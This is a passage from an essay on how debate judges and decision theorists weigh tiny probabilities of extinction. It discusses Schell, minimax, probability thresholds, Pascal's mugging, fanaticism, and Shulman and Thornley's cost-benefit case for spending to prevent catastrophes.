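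The jellyfish plan is different, because the reasons for expecting it to embolden China are not the same as the reasons for expecting it to calm China. One set may be better than the other, even if both are weak. Suppose a judge thinks that a plan will either raise the risk of extinction by 8 in a million or lower it by 8 in a million. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out. But if the judge leans only slightly towards the pessimistic story, at 60 to 40, the result is

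(0.6 × 8) − (0.4 × 8) = 1.6 in a million

which is 12,800 expected deaths, enough to outweigh the plan. A lean of 60 to 40 the other way would count as 12,800 deaths prevented, more than the 9,000 lives the plan was supposed to save in the first place. The jellyfish would hardly matter to the decision.

So an affirmative that makes Durland's reply needs to argue about the *net* effect. Evidence about what happened when rival countries cooperated on fishing or pollution would help more than another card on how a war might start. If small technical projects have usually left territorial disputes unchanged, both chains are weaker than they sounded, and any difference between them is probably smaller too.

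Durland didn't assume that the risks always cancel out. In his own debating he had argued that a free trade agreement with Taiwan would raise the risk of war with China enough to outweigh the economic benefits. That chain is shorter, and it starts with something China is known to care about, since China claims Taiwan and has long threatened to use force over it. The other side could reply that closer trade ties would give the United States more reason to defend Taiwan and so discourage an attack. A judge would then have to decide which effect was larger, but that question, unlike the jellyfish scenario, has a serious literature.

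## Tiny probabilities, vast stakes and the comparison with existential risk

Suppose a judge has carefully estimated the probability of a causal chain and still believes that a plan adds a few chances in a million to the risk of extinction. The judge then needs a rule for how much such a small probability should count. On this question, debaters most often quote Jonathan Schell, who argued that even a small chance of extinction should count as much as a certainty.

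### Schell's argument from infinity

Schell published *The Fate of the Earth* in 1982, while Americans were arguing about whether to freeze the production of nuclear weapons. Cheshier reprints the passage that debaters read. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. A full-scale nuclear war would damage the whole ecosphere as well as the places bombed, so it might kill everyone.
2. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, which Schell called the "second death". The stake is therefore, "humanly speaking, infinite".
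3. "A fraction of infinity is still infinity", so a small chance of this loss is morally the same as the certainty of it.
4. People must therefore treat the use of nuclear weapons as if they knew it would end the species.

Cheshier objects that the third step makes it impossible to compare nuclear risks, because a 1 percent chance of war and a 99 percent chance both count as infinite, though anyone would prefer the 1 percent. The step would also make everyday choices impossible, as in his joke about the shoes. Schell himself wrote that nothing could justify "the commission of crimes in order to prevent extinction", and that the obligation to treat others decently still holds. His work therefore gives weak support to a team that quotes it to defend violating people's rights.

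The hyperreal numbers can repair the ranking problem because they include infinite quantities of different sizes, so 1 percent of an infinite loss is smaller than 99 percent of the same loss. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) applies these numbers to ethics and economics, but acknowledges that they leave the problem of *fanaticism*, which is that on many theories any chance of an infinite value, however small, still outweighs every finite value.

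Schell's words also support less than debaters usually claim. He was unsure whether a nuclear war would kill everyone, which is a different question from whether a particular policy would start one. Following him in the six-step naval example would mean raising the last probability from 0.1 to 1 and leaving the other five unchanged. The risk would rise tenfold, but only to 84 in a million.

The loss from extinction probably isn't infinite either. A common estimate is that the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years, long enough for roughly ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) human lives. But a finite loss that large can have almost the same effect on the comparison as an infinite one. If the judge counts ten quadrillion lives instead of 8 billion, any added risk of extinction above about one in a trillion outweighs a plan that saves an expected 9,000 people.

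### Minimax and expected value

*Minimax* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignoring probabilities. When Berube attacked long causal chains, he was mainly attacking this rule, and he called the attitude behind it "ultrapessimism". The charge is fair, because under minimax a blind patient should refuse an operation that almost always restores sight but kills one patient in 100,000. The patient should still refuse if the operation killed one in a billion.

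Minimax doesn't reliably help the negative. Nuclear war is possible whether or not Congress passes the plan, so both options have the same worst outcome. The negative wins under minimax only if the judge overlooks the danger that exists without the plan.

Berube's charge doesn't apply to expected value. If the naval chain were a tenth as likely, the expected deaths would fall from 67,200 to 6,720 and the plan would win, while a judge using minimax would make the same decision as before. A judge who uses expected value can still reach very pessimistic decisions if both teams discuss only the disasters a plan might cause, but better information would correct that.

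The difficulty with expected value is that, as the stakes grow without limit, smaller and smaller chances can decide the round.

### Where to draw a threshold

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Durland proposes a similar approach for debate, in which judges would treat "ridiculous, unrealistic" scenarios as if their probability were "basically 0.0%". A judge might worry that this means intervening in the round, but Durland replies that if a team has shown that history contradicts an argument, a judge who privately decides that it "still has a chance" is arguably the one intervening.

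Most of his reasons have little to do with how small the probability is. He says that absurd scenarios misrepresent their sources, that they survive only because speeches are short, and that they put students off debate. The first two are good reasons to doubt that a team has shown any risk, since a judge doesn't have to assign a conspiracy theory a 1 percent chance just because it was published. But they aren't reasons to ignore a small risk that a team has shown. Taken literally, 0.0 percent would cover anything below 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000, and a 1-in-2,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 4 million expected deaths.

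Debaters who want a philosopher's support for a probability threshold cite Nicholas Rescher's *Risk* (1983), which defends the ordinary practice of treating sufficiently remote possibilities as if they could not happen. The hard part is deciding how remote a possibility must be. Cheshier warns students that they can't understand Rescher's position on unlikely catastrophes without reading the whole book and the wider literature on risk.

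In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis (2023) argues that one in a million is too high a threshold for ignoring a risk, since people routinely prevent or insure against risks of that size. Voting is another example. On one estimate, the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, depending on how close the race is. A person who ignored one-in-a-million chances would therefore have no reason to try to affect the result of any election with more than 10 million voters. The naval chain's probability, 8.4 in a million, is above this threshold. According to *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (2025), people have argued a great deal about how to respond to Pascalian cases and much less about where to draw a principled line.

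Small risks also add up. Suppose a government adopts 10,000 policies that each add 0.9 in a million to the risk of extinction. A judge who ignores anything below one in a million would approve them all, although together they would add almost 1 percent, or about 70 million expected deaths. The result can also depend on how someone describes the risk. If the naval war could start over any of ten islands, each with a 0.84-in-a-million chance of leading to extinction, a judge who considered the islands one at a time would ignore them all.

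The threshold makes more sense when applied to the total risk. But the total risk of extinction this century is probably far above one in a million even without the plan, so the affirmative can't use the threshold to dismiss a small increase in an already serious risk.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known argument for having some limit is *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff leads to an absurd choice. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents containing more than 7 trillion threes. Adding an arrow makes the threat incomparably larger but the story hardly more complicated, so someone who judges a story's probability by its complexity will lower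 the probability by far too little to compensate.

Pascal's wager promised infinite happiness for believing in God, and a skeptic can reply that a rival god might reward disbelief equally. Finite payoffs don't cancel as neatly, and Yudkowsky worried that an AI that calculated every probability would act on whatever tiny difference remained. He had no solution, but said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than give five dollars to the mugger in his thought experiment.

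Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay many times its contents. Pascal refuses, because the larger the promise, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can deliver any finite reward. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise he makes, whatever its size, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected reward is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

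Pascal's mistake may be agreeing to a fixed probability before he hears the offer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that a liar has every reason to exaggerate, and that anyone who made up large enough numbers could control a person who responded to such threats. Debate judges face a milder form of this problem, since debaters choose their impacts to win. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, give another reason to refuse. Pascal can discount the unlikely reward the mugger mentions if there are many similar, unmentioned rewards that he might receive for keeping his wallet.

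Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the mugging without magic. The mugger tells a descendant of Pascal in a pub that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer is also developing the only vaccine, but it needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so the mugger says Pascal must buy him a pint. The plague is assigned a probability of one in a billion, and the rest of the story, if the plague is real, one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion overall. But ten quadrillion future lives are at stake, so the pint saves an expected ten lives. Pascal objects that humanity is 99 percent likely to die out later anyway. Even then, the pint saves an expected tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days, though the mugger says 200.

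A debater would recognise this as a disadvantage to not buying a pint, with a link, internal links and an answer on uniqueness, because no other pub sells the beer. The mugger then warns Pascal that every choice will raise the same problem. Driving to one shop might cause a collision with an envoy about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally far-fetched story about the other shop, whose orange packaging might put a future leader in a rash mood. The mugger replies that the two risks are very unlikely to be exactly equal, so Pascal must work out which is larger before he buys groceries.

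### Whether a limit is rational

Few people would buy the pint for that reason, but it is hard to state a consistent rule against doing so. Suppose someone can save ten lives for certain. Most people would give up one hundredth of their chance of success to save a thousand times as many. If they repeat that exchange 1,400 times, their chance of success falls below one in a million. Anyone who accepts every exchange and ranks the options consistently must prefer that tiny chance to saving the ten for certain. To avoid that result, a person has to refuse one of the exchanges, however many lives it offers.

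Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism has other severe drawbacks. For example, it can make the ranking of two options depend on remote events that neither option affects, such as events in ancient Egypt. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of the arguments for fanaticism work only against the less plausible alternatives, and that others raise equal problems for fanaticism. Barrett compares theories of choice to classical mechanics, which works well at ordinary sizes and speeds but fails at the extremes.

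Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a position in between. He argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. In real circumstances, though, even people who dislike fanaticism must very often rank options by expected value, and so must sometimes give great weight to small probabilities. This view would probably allow Pascal to refuse the mugger, but is much less likely to allow a judge to ignore a risk of 8.4 in a million.

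### How existential-risk arguments differ from debate chains

Balfour's mugger takes his numbers from serious research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Debaters draw on the same research when they quote Bostrom, much as an earlier generation quoted Schell. Neither Bostrom's dialogue nor Balfour's mentions competitive debate or makes the comparison that follows.

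Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* is a good example of serious research on existential risk. They collect several estimates each for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, rather than choosing an outcome and looking for quotations that lead to it. For nuclear war, they cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 5 percent over a century, their own of about 3 percent, and a forecast of 11 percent by 2070 from the forecasting site Metaculus. They also point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and declassified accounts of false alarms.

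The estimates still have weaknesses that Berube would recognise. Several of the estimates come from the same small community of researchers, so they may share errors. The combined total that Shulman and Thornley use relies on Ord's figures alone. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative, and note that machine learning researchers' answers to an earlier survey shifted implausibly when the questions changed slightly.

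The probabilities are also far larger than in a typical debate chain. Ord's figures of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war combine to give about a 17 percent chance that at least one kills 5 billion people or more within a century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

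But a disadvantage concerns the difference a plan makes, so the fair comparison is with how much a policy could reduce the danger. Shulman and Thornley claim that ten years of precautions would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is about 120 times the added risk in the naval example, but it is the least well-supported number in their argument. To defend it, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and suggest that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which seems plausible but is a judgment.

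A single person's donation or career would change the risk much less, so the comparison with a mugging is stronger in that case. In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Wiblin answers that people don't object to voting or campaigning on these grounds, even though one person is very unlikely to change an election's result.

It is also easier to tell whether many of the precautions would help or harm. They include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. A debater could invent a story in which better masks cause a pandemic, but it would be much less convincing than the story in which they help. Existential-risk arguments about nuclear policy can have the same problem as the jellyfish plan, because the effects of nuclear measures are harder to judge. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree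 about the effects of the ones they list.

### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley use the same cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to road safety, so their argument doesn't depend on ten quadrillion lives being at stake. A 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five-ninths of the world's people would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per death prevented, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that benefit is worth about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7 percent a year, which reduces it to $646 billion. They expect the precautions to cost less than $400 billion.

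The margin is not enormous, since on these assumptions the precautions would stop being worth their cost if they lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. But the assumptions are deliberately cautious, and the case for some of the spending doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic precautions would cost.

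*Longtermists*, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often make a stronger argument based on the enormous number of people who might one day live. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots" as a guide for democratic governments because it could justify policies that voters would not accept. One example is cutting Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies, whose residents would live in isolation and train to rebuild civilisation.

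Critics also compare this stronger argument with a mugging, and a high risk of catastrophe strengthens their objection, because the tiny probability they often have in mind is the chance that humanity will have a vast future at all. If humanity faced a 10 percent risk of extinction every century, it would last about ten centuries on average. At 10 billion lives a century, that is 100 billion lives, a hundred-thousandth of the ten quadrillion in Balfour's dialogue. To reach the larger figure, humanity would have to reduce the risk almost to zero and keep it there for about a million centuries.

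Some longtermists think their view holds even if people ignore very small probabilities. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* outlines an argument for this by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, who accepts that ignoring them would protect people from Pascal's mugging. Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't depend on whether they are right. About 80 percent of the American life-years that their precautions would save belong to people already alive, and the benefit to those people alone is worth about $517 billion.
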